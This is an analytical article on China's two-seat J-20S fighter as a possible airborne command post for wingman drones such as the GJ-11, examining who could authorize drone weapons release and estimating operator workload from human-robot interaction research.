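# The two-seat J-20 as an airborne command post for drone wingmen

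## The aircraft, the drones and the decisions behind a strike

The J-20S is the two-seat version of the J-20, a stealth fighter that the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) builds for China's air force. The original J-20 and its upgraded version, the J-20A, carry only a pilot, while the J-20S has a second crew member behind the pilot. Chinese designers and state-media commentators say that this rear-seat officer can direct drones that fly and fight alongside the fighter. Some of those drones carry bombs or missiles, so a person or software has to decide when one of them may fire. Statements about "commanding" drones rarely make clear who or what makes that decision.

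### The two-seat J-20

The single-seat J-20 first flew in January 2011 and appeared at the Zhuhai airshow, China's main aerospace exhibition, in November 2016. Rumours of a two-seater began in 2018. According to The Aviationist's *China Officially Unveils The J-20S, The World’s First Two-Seat Stealth Fighter* (2024), observers spotted a prototype in primer paint taxiing at the Chengdu plant in October 2021, and it flew the next month. The defence publisher Janes described a longer canopy over two seats, one behind the other. The prototype lacked the single-seater's grey nose cone, which suggested that its radar had not yet been installed.

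China's Ministry of National Defence announced on 11 November 2024 that AVIC had "declassified" the two-seat J-20S, according to Airforce Technology's *China declassifies world first fifth generation stealth fighter variant*. AVIC displayed a half-size model at Zhuhai that month, according to Kadidal's *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft*. The aircraft flew in public on 3 September 2025, in the military parade over Beijing. Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China’s Air Power*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, places it at the head of its formation. For the next Zhuhai show, due on 7–13 December 2026, Global Times' *China’s J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* lists the J-20A among the flying displays but does not mention the J-20S, which may therefore not fly there.

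Apart from the seat and the canopy, the differences from the single-seater are known mostly from AVIC's own description. In November 2024, the reporter 樊 (Fan Wei) wrote in the Chinese edition of the state-run newspaper *Global Times* that AVIC describes the aircraft as a heavy, medium-to-long-range, multirole stealth fighter that can operate together with drones and has stronger situational awareness, electronic jamming and "tactical command and control" than the J-20. The description contains no figures, including for the number of drones or the range of the link to them.

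Zhang Xuefeng, a military commentator whom 樊 interviewed, pointed out that the bigger canopy needed for a second seat makes it harder to keep the aircraft stealthy and fast. America's two stealth fighters, the F-22 and F-35, have one seat each. The purpose of the J-20's second seat is also unclear from the aircraft's name. Joe (2021), in *殲-20最新發展*, used "J-20S" as an unofficial label in which the S stood for two seats (双座, *shuangzuo*), while Kadidal notes that China usually reserves that letter for trainers.

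### What a wingman drone does

A wingman drone, or "loyal wingman", is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes tasks from it. It can fly ahead as a sensor, so the fighter can avoid revealing itself by keeping its own radar off. It can also carry extra weapons, jam enemy radars and radios, or act as a decoy that draws fire. According to Aita, the FH-97A, a Chinese wingman drone marketed under the Feihong name, can do most of these things and can also carry small loitering munitions (expendable drones that circle before diving on a target) in its weapons bay. 樊 reports that drone developers at an earlier Zhuhai show told *Global Times* a wingman could also filter and merge its sensor data and help the pilot make decisions.

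The other relevant drone is the GJ-11, a flying-wing stealth attack drone that has been in air force service since 2025, according to state media. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, lists air strikes and the suppression of air defences among the drone's missions and has called it a future loyal wingman. But according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), operators already control the whole flight from a command cabin, a ground station that a transport aircraft can carry to the front. A J-20S crew flying with a GJ-11 is therefore not necessarily controlling it.

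### One strike in six steps

Suppose a J-20S and two GJ-11s are sent to open a gap in an enemy's air defences by destroying a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles.

The *mission orders*, set before take-off, fix which aircraft go, the area they may attack in, the kinds of target they may hit and the limits they must respect. Over the area, a receiver on one drone picks up radar pulses from a hillside. This is *detection*, and it shows only that something there is transmitting. *Identification* is the judgement that the pulses match a known missile-guidance radar and not a civilian weather radar, one of China's own radars or a cheap enemy decoy. An error in identification carries through every later step, however careful the later decisions are.

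*Target assignment* comes next. A person or a program assigns the radar to the drone on the left and keeps the other drone in reserve. The left-hand drone turns towards the radar and perhaps opens its weapons bay, but it does not yet have permission to shoot. Minutes may pass, in which the radar can shut down or drive off, or a closer look can reveal a clinic next door. *Release authorization* is the decision that the drone may now fire its weapon at this radar. *Abort* is the decision to call off the attack. This is easy before the weapon leaves the bay, but afterwards it is possible only if the weapon can still receive orders or has a safe way to miss.

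These divisions are an aid to analysis, not Chinese doctrine. Chinese researchers divide the work differently. *有人/无人机协同作战* (张, 李 and colleagues, 2023), a review of crewed-uncrewed teaming (crewed aircraft and drones carrying out one mission together), lists detection and situational awareness, mission planning, command decision-making and formation control among the key technologies. It has no separate heading for release authorization, which would presumably fall under "command decision-making" along with target assignment. A reader could therefore learn that a rear-seat officer makes command decisions without learning whether those include the decision to fire.

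American officials have treated weapons release as a separate decision. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* (2022) reports that US Air Force officials said a human would have to approve before a drone could launch a weapon, though this rule leaves open which human. The officials were still working out how pilots would interact with their future wingman drones.

Five candidates could make the decisions behind a strike in the Chinese formation: the front-seat pilot, the rear-seat officer, a ground operator in the command cabin, a higher headquarters, and the drone's own software.

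| Step | Who or what could hold it |
|---|---|
| Mission orders | Higher headquarters; the rear-seat officer, if headquarters lets the crew re-plan in flight |
| Detection | The drone's sensors and software; the sensors of the J-20S or of another aircraft |
| Identification | The drone's software; the rear-seat officer; the ground operator |
| Target assignment | The rear-seat officer; the front-seat pilot; the ground operator; headquarters; software that shares out targets among drones |
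| Release authorization | Any of the five; headquarters may give it in advance |
| Abort | Anyone with a working link to the drone; its software, if it has a rule for a lost link or a changed target |

A drone can be controlled directly from the crewed aircraft or from a separate station in the air, on the ground or at sea, according to European Security & Defence's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Airborne Systems* (2022). When 吕, 冉 and colleagues surveyed the field in *有人/无人机智能协同* (2024), ground control was still the main method and some drones needed two or more operators each, so it is hard to see how a fighter pilot could take over the whole job. Shi, Li and colleagues write in *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (2024) that controlling drones puts excessive decision-making and operating burdens on pilots. One of them works at AVIC's Chengdu company, which makes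 the J-20. A second crew member is one remedy. Shi and colleagues propose another, a framework built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The two remedies can be combined, so a second crew member does not show that a person makes every decision.

It can be hard to tell who authorized a strike, for two reasons. First, permission can come long before the shot. If the mission orders allow an attack on any radar of a given type that transmits inside a given area before noon, headquarters has authorized the release in advance, and the software only checks whether the conditions hold. The rear-seat officer might watch all this with only the power to abort. Second, the person who releases a weapon need not be the person who permits it. A ground operator can press the button with permission from an officer standing behind her or from a rear-seat officer hundreds of kilometres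 away.

### Five Chinese verbs

Much of the evidence about the J-20S is in Chinese, and a good deal depends on which verb a speaker chose.

指挥 (*zhihui*, command) means a superior giving tasks, setting priorities and moving forces. The term fits mission orders and target assignment. Whether it also covers weapons release depends on which decisions the commander keeps and which he delegates, and readers can't determine that from the word alone. The English term is no more precise. NATO C2COE's *Mapping of C2* (2020) quotes the alliance's one agreed definition of command and control, which combines commanders' authority with their "direction and co-ordination" of forces and the carrying out of orders.

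控制 (*kongzhi*, control) implies more direct operation of the drone. Someone who controls a drone sets its course, points its sensors and may operate its weapons, as the GJ-11's ground operators do. Zhang Xuefeng used this verb after the 2025 parade, saying in *歼-20S首次亮相* (樊 and 刘, 2025) that the second pilot can send instructions (发送指令) to wingman drones and control them as they carry out combat tasks. Of the usual phrasings, this one gives the rear-seat officer the most direct role in firing weapons, though it still allows for someone else to give permission.

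The Aviationist quotes Song Zhongping, a regular commentator in state media, as saying in English translation that the J-20S can "guide drones to carry out strikes". The original word was probably 引导 (*yindao*, guide), though this is a guess from the English translation. 引导 means steering something towards its target, as a ground controller talks a fighter onto an intercept. The guide passes on the target's location, and another person may decide whether to fire.

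Of these verbs, 协同 (*xietong*, coordinate) implies the least. It means that two parties act together, but neither has to be in charge. It appears in the standard Chinese term for crewed-uncrewed teaming (有人无人协同) and in AVIC's description of the J-20S. If a source uses only this verb, we learn that the aircraft share a mission but nothing more about any of the six steps.

Of the five terms, only 授权 (*shouquan*, authorize) could refer explicitly to authorizing a weapon's release. Its object still matters, because a headquarters can also 授权 an officer to plan a route. If an official source said that the rear-seat officer authorizes a weapon's release, that would nearly settle the matter.

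In a CCTV report of 1 November 2026 on the J-20 family, the commentator Wang Mingliang says that the rear-seat officer supplies information to other aircraft, indicates targets (目標指示), allocates combat tasks (分配作戰任務), and coordinates and controls (協調控制), according to the Chinese wording in HK01's *殲-20亮相十周年* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *官媒披露歼-20十年迭代细节 双座型或承担空中作战指挥功能* gives the same list, and neither account uses 授权 ("authorise"). In the English version from Global Times (2026), the officer helps to "assign targets". That may be a fair rendering of allocating combat tasks, but it loses the distinction between allocating tasks and indicating a target, which only means passing on where it is. The absence of 授权 is little evidence that the officer lacks the power to order a shot, because a broadcast for the general public has no particular reason to explain who holds that power.

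### How much weight each kind of source carries

The best sources on who may authorize a strike are texts that the armed forces or the Defence Ministry issue in their own name, because only the body that makes the rules on firing can state them. The manufacturer, AVIC, comes next. It knows what the rear cockpit contains and what the data links can carry, but it does not decide what the air force lets an officer do with them, and it has an interest in promoting the aircraft. A named designer often gives more technical detail than the company does, but he describes what he intended or thought feasible, perhaps years before the air force took delivery.

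State-media commentators rank below these. Many know the subject well, but they do not speak officially for the armed forces, and their wording usually reflects this. Zhang Xuefeng said in 2024 that the J-20S "may" (或将) be able to direct wingmen, and added that every country was still exploring how crewed aircraft and drones should work together. Fu Qianshao, another commentator, began his 2025 assessment with "if it really does have the ability".

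According to The Aviationist's summary, the Defence Ministry's November 2024 announcement contains a statement by an AVIC spokesman, Wu Jiwei, and Song's remark about guiding drones. Each carries only its speaker's authority, and does not become armed-forces policy because the ministry relayed it.

Foreign reports are the least reliable sources on this question because they tend to drop the hedges in the Chinese texts. Wang Mingliang said on 1 November 2026 that the J-20 "may" (可能) take on the function of controlling a wider combat system. Eight days later, El Español's *China dedica el segundo asiento de su caza biplaza J-20S* (2026) reported that Beijing had decided to give the second seat to an operator of drone swarms. Aita is a specialist and far more careful, but he also goes beyond the Chinese texts in places. He writes that officials at a press conference stressed the J-20S's links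 to navigation satellites and ground radars. His footnote cites an article on the web portal China.com that is headlined with the question of whether the J-20S would appear at the parade.

Translation can change whether the operator or the drone appears to have acted. CCTV interviewed a GJ-11 operator, Shi Xiaoran, about a live strike in which cloud hid the target on the first pass. According to UA.News' *China says GJ-11 drone carried out first strike mission*, a Ukrainian summary, she found the target and released the munition. According to Știrile ProTV's *Noi imagini cu drona „invizibilă” a Chinei*, a Romanian summary, the drone identified the target and launched the weapon. A reader would need the Chinese original to choose between the two accounts.

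Outside analysts can be ahead of official sources on what the aircraft looks like, though not on who may fire. Janes described the two-seat cockpit from photographs in 2021, three years before the Defence Ministry acknowledged that the aircraft existed.

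## What the J-20's designers said before the aircraft was shown, 2019 to 2022

Yang Wei, the J-20's chief designer, made several public remarks that reporters connected with a two-seat version before AVIC displayed one in 2024. He said that such an aircraft would not be a trainer and that its purpose would be to improve the equipment. As far as the published reports show, he never said that the second crew member would command drones. That idea came from commentators in China and the United States, some of whom placed it directly beside his words.

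### The hint of 2019

The hint of a two-seat J-20 reported in 2019 came from an earlier remark by Yang that did not mention a second seat. On 16 January 2019 CCTV showed a computer-generated image of a two-seat J-20, according to Tate in *China may be developing first two-seat stealth combat aircraft*. News reports that week linked the image to Yang's remark, which Defense Mirror's *China's J-20 Stealth Jet to Spawn 2-Seater Bomber, Electronic Warfare (EW) aircraft* (2019) traces to the *People's Daily* of March 2018. Yang had said that the J-20 "will be serialized", which presumably means developed into a series of versions, and that its combat capability would keep improving. In an interview that Henri K. translated in *J-20 Chief Engineer Talks NextGen Hunter*, he said that more variants would follow but did not describe them.

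The suggested uses came from other people. Global Times reported on the day of the broadcast that a two-seater might become a bomber, a carrier-based aircraft or an electronic warfare aircraft, which jams or deceives enemy radars and radios. Army Recognition's *Chinese J-20 variant may be fist two-seat stealth fighter jet* attributes this list to unnamed "Chinese military experts". The list does not include drones, and all three uses concern the J-20's own weapons and equipment rather than any of the six steps in a drone's strike. The experts also pointed to the large amounts of information on a future battlefield, according to DefenceTalk's *J-20 Variant May Be World's First Two-Seat Stealth Fighter Jet* (2019). That point relates at most to detection and identification.

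### Yang's article of June 2020

*Development of future fighters* (2020), an opinion article by Yang in the Chinese journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, discusses people and software in air combat. Yang pays particular attention to the OODA loop, a model by the American strategist John Boyd in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients himself, decides and acts, and tries to complete the loop faster than his opponent.

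章节 (Zhang Jie), who summarised the article for the Chinese edition of *Global Times* in July 2020, lists three eras of this contest. In the first, the more agile aircraft had the advantage. That era is ending because most air combat now takes place beyond visual range. Yang's example was Turkey's F-4E, an old fighter that can beat 1980s designs such as the Su-27 at long range now that it has a new radar and modern cockpit displays. In the second era, the advantage goes to the side that gathers more information and denies it to the enemy. The third, "OODA 3.0", begins with artificial intelligence.

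In OODA 3.0, software helps at every step of the loop, but the pilot still decides. EurAsian Times reports that Yang expected artificial intelligence to process information for pilots, who would need "sharp analysis, and sound decision-making" to use it. According to Alert 5's *J-20 chief designer on OODA 2.0*, he argued that the speed of human decisions determines who wins an air battle, and that artificial intelligence can speed up those decisions. On the longer term, he says in Henri K.'s translation that artificial intelligence can either help the pilot or replace him, and he declines to dwell on the choice between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

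Boyd's loop combines the two decisions that matter most for a drone's strike. Observing and orienting correspond roughly to detection and identification, but "decide" covers both target assignment and release authorization. This is harmless when one pilot picks the target and fires his own missile. If a drone carries the missile, the pilot has to send it an order, which could be a task or a permission to fire. According to 章节, Yang's article discussed autonomy, human-machine teaming and the relation between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but it contained no firm conclusion about future fighters and nothing about Chinese ones. Yang cited the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, so he knew of at least one official rule on the subject, though the citation does not show whether he agreed with it.

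### Rick Joe and the doubts of 2020

Two months after Yang's article, a Hong Kong newspaper reported in *China unveils two-seater design for stealth plane based on J-20 fighter* (Chan, 2020) that China was developing the two-seater as an early-warning aircraft and a command centre for jets and rocket launchers. Its crew would sit side by side, as in Russia's Su-34. Song Zhongping, a commentator Chan interviewed, doubted that this would be quick. He said a two-seat design would need major changes to the aircraft's shape, and the result would no longer be a J-20. Four years later, Song told reporters that the J-20S could guide drones to their targets.

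Rick Joe, an analyst of the Chinese military, criticized the report in The Diplomat's *Will China Roll Out a Twin Seat J-20* (2020). The picture offered as evidence for side-by-side seats came from a study of ejection seats. It showed an aircraft without canards, the small wings ahead of the J-20's main wings, and gave no sign of side-by-side seating. Joe expected one seat behind the other, because widening the J-20's nose for two seats abreast would amount to designing a new aircraft. He was equally wary of the 2019 reports. He wrote that even state-owned Chinese television and newspapers almost never get exclusive information about important weapons.

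Joe then guessed, labelling this as speculation, that the second crew member would have two jobs. The first would be battle management, which means following the whole battle through other aircraft's sensors and setting priorities among friendly forces. Of the six steps, this covers detection, identification and changes to the mission orders. The second job would be controlling drones. Joe went further here than the Chinese commentators by describing a controller who "acts as the decision maker and overseer" of drone formations, including those on strike missions. This could cover target assignment, release authorization and abort, but he did not discuss these steps separately.

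Joe wanted the controller in a fighter because heavy jamming can cut the link between a drone and a distant operator. He thought that even with much more autonomous drones, someone within line of sight would still have to make tactical decisions and react to sudden changes. His reasoning leaves open whether the controller would approve each shot or only redirect the formation.

Joe considered the other proposed roles less likely:

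- **Bombing.** China's larger strike missiles, such as the KD-20 and YJ-12, do not fit in the J-20's weapons bays. Making the bays big enough would enlarge the aircraft so much that a new bomber would probably make more sense.
- **Electronic warfare.** Air forces increasingly carry jamming equipment in pods under the aircraft. Even carefully shaped pods would probably make a J-20 much easier to see on radar than a second cockpit would.

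He also conceded that a single-seat J-20 could manage a battle and control drones to some extent. He said the second seat lets one person concentrate on those jobs while the other flies and fights, but makes the aircraft slightly heavier and slightly less agile and stealthy.

Joe called the aircraft "a tentative prospect", partly because Chinese military watchers with good track records had spoken of both jobs. A Chinese translation that Taiwan's defence ministry published in February 2021, *殲-20最新發展*, nearly reverses this by stating that those watchers considered the two-seater a mere flash in the pan (曇花一現). It also renders Joe's "decision maker" as someone who issues instructions (下達指令), a narrower role.

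### The image and the list of January 2021

On 8 January 2021 AVIC released a computer-generated image of the two-seat J-20 in a video for the tenth anniversary of the J-20's first flight. Dominguez reports in *AVIC releases CGI of twin-seat J-20 fighter aircraft* that the image shows four of the aircraft in formation and that AVIC gave no details about them. Enthusiasts had circulated such pictures for years, so this one mattered mainly because it came from the manufacturer.

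The clip in the *South China Morning Post*'s *China's air force unveils new twin-seat J-20 stealth fighter jet in video* is a music video in which three men sing a patriotic song. The four aircraft appear briefly in formation, and the clip shows none of the six steps. The newspaper credited it to the air force, probably because it confused the clip with a recruitment film the air force released at about the same time. Zhao (2021) wrote in *AVIC building twin-seat version of top fighter jet*, published in the state-run *China Daily*, that AVIC was "poised to develop" the aircraft.

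Two days after the video, Liu (2021) wrote in the Global Times article *Twin-seat variation & domestic engine-equipped version of J-20 make official appearances* that a two-seat J-20 "could be used for electronic warfare, command of wingman drones or bombing". The newspaper's 2019 list had a carrier-based role instead of drone command. Liu attributed the new list to analysts, not to AVIC or Yang. "Command" would normally include mission orders and target assignment, but it may or may not include authorizing weapons release.

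A second seat also had more ordinary explanations. The War Zone's *Ten Years Ago Today China's J-20 Stealth Fighter First Flew* noted that a two-seater with dual controls would be useful for training pilots new to the J-20. Most of China's modern fighters already had combat-capable two-seat versions, and a second pilot would help on long missions over areas such as the South China Sea.

### "Certainly not a trainer"

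Yang rejected the training explanation at the Zhuhai airshow in September 2021, when journalists asked him about a two-seat J-20. He jokingly asked whether there was a two-seater now (现在有双座机吗), then said that if there was one, it was certainly not a trainer (一定不是教练机) and its developers must have built it to improve equipment (装备提升). The Chinese wording comes from a report in Xinmin Weekly (2021), a Shanghai magazine, not from a transcript of the event.

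This was Yang's most specific statement about the two-seater in these years. It rules out one purpose but not the others, since a bomber, a jamming aircraft and a command post for drones would all count as improvements in equipment. He mentioned none of the six steps. At the same show he hinted to Global Times that the J-20 had three versions, according to Aviation Week's *Video Of Mysterious Chinese Twin-seat Stealth Fighter Emerges*.

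About a month after the joke, on 26 October, images of the taxiing prototype appeared on Chinese social media (Rupprecht and Dominguez, 2021). Its seats were one behind the other, as Joe had expected. In *Image emerges of CAIG's two-seat J-20 prototype in flight*, Dominguez and Rupprecht suggested that the aircraft's name would eventually show its purpose. By their rule, a combat version of the J-20A would normally become the J-20B, while a trainer would take an S. The air force's choice of "J-20S" fits neither this rule nor Yang's remark. The photographs show a second seat but do not show what authority its occupant would have.

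American writers suggested the link to drones. The War Zone's *This Is Our First Look At A Two-Seat Variant Of China's J-20* named two possible partners, the FH-97 and a stealthy combat drone called Dark Sword, but cautioned that the images might not be real. Xinmin Weekly then quoted Yang, the chief designer, on improving the equipment. To explain how a two-seater would do that, it cited The War Zone's suggestion that the rear-seat officer would run the radar and weapons and also act as a specialist drone controller. The magazine added that Chinese commentators had published similar analyses online.

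Xinmin Weekly itself described the rear-seat officer as coordinating and commanding (协调指挥) large numbers of drones in combat. That covers mission orders and target assignment, but the magazine did not discuss who would authorize firing. Like Joe, it doubted that bombing was the two-seater's main purpose, because China already had the J-16 for heavy strikes and bombs under a J-20's wings would spoil its stealth.

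According to Huang's *Could drone pairing be the future for China's twin-seater J-20 fighter?*, a Chinese military magazine cited Yang in 2022 on the purpose of the two-seater and suggested pairing the aircraft with drones. Huang presents the drone proposal as the magazine's, not Yang's. Huang also reported that another Chinese magazine, *Ordnance Industry Science Technology*, argued that the J-20 would need a second crew member as it took on more tasks. That magazine expected the two-seater to attack enemy electronics and work with drone swarms, which involves coordination but does not place any of the six steps in the rear seat.

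### The animation of 2022

Foreign accounts also mention a 2022 animation in which a two-seat J-20 flies with GJ-11 drones. The original clip has not been traced, and its date and publisher are unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence of what the designers intended. Even an official animation would show only that someone imagined the aircraft flying together. It could suggest that the J-20 assigns targets if it showed the J-20 giving a drone a task, but it would need a caption or voice-over to explain who authorized the drone to fire.

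At an AVIC press conference in Zhuhai on 7 November 2022, Yang described combinations of aircraft that can fight as small systems, such as four J-20s, or a J-20 with two older fighter types. *China's J-20 fighter jet to keep receiving upgrades* (Liu and Fan, 2022) reports that he added that "recent news reports" suggested the J-20 could fly together with drones, and that this too was a system. He did not identify the reports, though he may have had the animation in mind. A chief designer presumably knows whether his aircraft can work with drones, and attributing the idea to the press let him encourage it without confirming anything. He did not mention the second seat or any of the six steps.

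Wang Ya'nan, chief editor of the Beijing magazine *Aerospace Knowledge*, soon went further. He told Global Times that combat data from the rear seat could train artificial intelligence that might eventually replace its occupant, according to EurAsian Times' *China's J-20 'Racing Ahead' Of F-22, F-35 Fighters*. Software would then make the rear-seat officer's decisions, possibly including release authorization, though Wang did not say which decisions those were. AVIC's own public mention of a command role, which Kadidal reported, came only in November 2024.

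## The 2024 unveiling and the argument for a second seat

On 9 November 2024, three days before the Zhuhai airshow opened, Fan Wei (樊) of *Global Times* came across a model of the J-20S in AVIC's exhibition hall. The resulting article combines AVIC's description of what the aircraft can do with an interview with Zhang Xuefeng. The argument that the second crew member should command drones comes from Zhang, not AVIC.

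### AVIC's description

According to Fan, AVIC lists air combat and precision strikes on land and sea targets first. It describes awareness, jamming and command as "more prominent" (更加突出) than on the J-20, and says the aircraft "also has" (还具备) the ability to fight in coordination with drones.

"More prominent" is a comparison, so the single-seat J-20 presumably already has some tactical command and control. AVIC mentioned the drones in a separate clause, so it claimed that the J-20S can command and that it can work with drones, which is slightly weaker than claiming that it commands drones. AVIC also described only the aircraft in its list and did not mention a job for the second crew member.

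*China Daily* carried nearly the same list a day later. Zhao (2024), in *Twin-seat J-20S stealth fighter to be unveiled*, attributes the list to AVIC's spokesman Wu Jiwei, who said the aircraft "can team up with unmanned planes in air combat". The Defence Ministry's announcement of 11 November cited this article, according to Airforce Technology, so the announcement is not a separate source for the aircraft's abilities.

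Some foreign coverage went further. Army Recognition's *China’s new dual-seat J-20S stealth fighter pioneers advanced drone control capability* says the rear seat provides "control over swarms" of drones, but neither Fan nor Zhao mentions swarms.

### Zhang's argument

Zhang began with older fighters, which usually appeared first as single-seaters and later gained two-seat versions. Air forces wanted the second seat partly so that an instructor could fly with a pilot new to the type. The aircraft also had little automation and were hard to fly, so a second person ran the radar search and the missile attack. Fan's example is the J-10S, the two-seat version of China's J-10 fighter, which is used to train pilots in peacetime and can fight in wartime.

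Zhang thinks technology has weakened both reasons. Realistic simulators can now replace much of the training in the air, and automation has made stealth fighters easier to handle. Stealth has also made the larger canopy a bigger drawback. He said the United States had considered a two-seat stealth fighter after developing the F-22 but dropped the idea because of cost and other factors.

Wingman drones are the new reason for a second seat. Zhang said that with better networks, automatic data processing and artificial intelligence, a second crew member could process data and command (指挥) the aircraft flying alongside. Some of those drones could launch weapons.

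Zhang treats artificial intelligence as making the second crew member more useful, but he does not explain why directing drones would be harder to automate than searching with a radar. If automation made the old radar operator unnecessary, it might do the same for a drone commander.

Some commentators still gave the older reasons for a second seat. Fu Qianshao told Zhao that the rear seat could have backup flight controls in case the pilot was incapacitated or the main system failed. He added that a separate weapons operator would make better use of guided munitions and the link to early-warning aircraft. Song Zhongping also described the person in the back as a weapons operator.

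Zhang's account of the old reasons for a second seat caused some confusion abroad. Kadidal, citing an expert in *Global Times*, writes that the second crew member of the J-20S could "manage complex operations such as radar detection and missile attack". That phrase comes from the newspaper's English version, *China debuts scale model of J-20S* (2024), where Zhang is explaining why previous generations had two seats.

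### The number 10

Zhang compared the crewed fighter to a football team's number 10, traditionally the playmaker, who usually plays just behind the strikers and both scores goals and sets them up for others. In Fan's article, the fighter can score, direct the attack, and provide the "assist" (助攻) from which a drone "scores" (得分).

The comparison fits target assignment well but not release authorization. A playmaker sees more of the pitch than the striker and chooses who gets the ball, much as a rear-seat officer with a wide picture of the battle might choose which drone attacks a radar. But a striker does not wait for the playmaker's permission to shoot, so the comparison, taken literally, would leave the decision to fire with the drone. Zhang was explaining a second seat to newspaper readers and probably did not intend this, so the comparison is not evidence of whether a human or the drone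 would make that decision.

Zhang was also tentative about this role, saying only that the J-20S "may" be able to perform it. He inferred the ability from the general direction of aviation technology in China and abroad, and based part of his description of wingman drones on foreign programmes. Later in the interview he said more firmly that, in his view, the J-20S can command drones in combat, but he immediately added that all countries were still exploring. He called China's choice of a two-seater a pioneering "attempt and exploration" (尝试和探索).

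Global Times' English version keeps part of this caution, saying that the J-20S "has potential as a command aircraft", but omits the football comparison and the remark about exploring. Zhang repeated the comparison after the September 2025 Beijing parade. By then he was saying that one more pilot "means having one more mission commander", according to DefenseMirror's *China Debuts “World’s First” Twin Seater Stealth Jet, J-20S*. State television did not describe more fully how the two seats divide the work until 2026.

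### Release authorization in the texts of 2024

None of the three newspaper articles from November 2024 mentions release authorization. Fan's article mainly uses the verb 指挥 (command) for what the second crew member does with drones, and never uses 授权 (authorize). The drone developer it quotes does not mention firing either. Song's remark about guiding drones, which Zhao also quotes, comes closest, but it does not extend to approving a shot.

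Zhang expected some drones to launch weapons but did not say whether someone would have to approve each shot. We can infer little about the air force's rules from this omission, but it leaves his workload argument incomplete, because the work of directing a drone depends a good deal on whether each shot needs approval.

### How many drones one person can direct

Commentators outside China have made the workload argument more strongly than Zhang did. The Aviationist wrote in 2024 that people can process only a limited amount of information from many displays and sources, and that it is "simply unthinkable" for a lone pilot to direct drones, act as an airborne command post and also carry out an assigned mission.

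Research on human-robot interaction offers a way to put rough numbers on this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003, which estimates how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two quantities behind it. *Neglect time* is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best performance. For drones, the formula is:

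drones per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a wingman drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it. After dealing with one drone, the rear-seat officer has 60 seconds before it needs her again. She can deal with four others in that time, so she can manage five altogether. If each contact also includes approving a shot, and checking the target and giving permission takes another 15 seconds, each contact takes 30 seconds. She can then deal with only two others in the 60 seconds, which reduces the total to three.

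Olsen and Goodrich also express the same relation as a share of a person's attention. A drone that needs 15 seconds out of every 75 takes up a fifth of someone's time. The table below uses this share to compare the officer, who is assumed to have no other job, with a lone pilot, who also has to fly and fight and is assumed to have 40 percent of her time to spare. All the inputs are invented, and the results are rounded down.

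| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Drones, rear-seat officer | Drones, lone pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders only | 60 s | 15 s | 5 | 2 |
| A shot to approve at one contact in four | 60 s | 18.75 s on average | 4 | 1 |
| A shot to approve at every contact | 60 s | 30 s | 3 | 1 |
| More independent drones, orders only | 300 s | 15 s | 21 | 8 |
| More independent drones, a shot to approve at every contact | 300 s | 30 s | 11 | 4 |

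The second seat helps in every row, but a lone pilot can direct more independent drones than an officer can direct drones that need constant attention. Better software could therefore help more than another crew member. Even with independent drones, requiring approval cuts the number an officer can direct from 21 to 11.

Averages also understate the delay at the busiest moments. A strike plan may have several drones reach their targets together to overwhelm the defences. If five requests for permission arrive at the same moment and each decision takes 15 seconds, the officer won't start on the last one for a minute, which is long enough for a mobile radar to shut down.

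The formula gives an upper limit. It treats the drones as identical and independent, but drones in a real formation may carry different equipment and rely on one another's sensors. Olsen and Goodrich warned that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. Trust matters too, because a person who distrusts a robot will step in long before it needs help.

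*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the limit is usually too high. Both of the most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle in the study. The paper also compared how long a robot can actually manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the further the team fell below its theoretical maximum.

### Experiments with simulated strikes

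The experiment closest to the J-20S case simulated the same kind of mission as the strike on a missile-guidance radar. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, asked 12 people to supervise four drones attacking air defences. Nine were serving officers or members of a student military training corps, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service.

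The drones took off with their routes and targets already set. Participants had to change the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, tell the drones to arm and fire. The software allowed either action only when it met preset rules of engagement. Each participant trained for at least 90 minutes, then did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and the other with 13.

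Cummings and Mitchell tested four levels of assistance, with three people at each:

- **Table.** The software listed the schedule as text.
- **Timeline.** It displayed the same schedule as a coloured chart.
- **Recommendations.** It also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work.
- **Automatic firing.** It armed and fired the weapons itself once the rules allowed, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

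In the last version, the operator no longer authorized the shot and could only abort it. She was still responsible for judging whether firing was appropriate.

Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out a problem and sent a solution, and 35 seconds in a queue when several needed help at once. The longest waits, averaging 263.7 seconds, came when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Some participants forgot to arm and fire at a target, leaving the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

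Cummings and Mitchell then added the waits outside the interaction to the formula's interaction time, which lowered its predictions by 36 to 67 percent. In the worked example, that would reduce five drones to three or even one. The 36 percent drop came with automatic firing, so automating the shot did not remove the human limit, because people still lost track of what the drones were doing.

More help from the computer could make things worse. In the busier session, people who received recommendations became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped watching the drones. Their drones queued longer than drones with automatic firing. A rear-seat officer with a badly designed display could have the same problem.

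The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalizing from so few participants. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds do not apply to a real mission. The ranking of the causes is probably more useful than the numbers.

### Robots in mazes and larger groups

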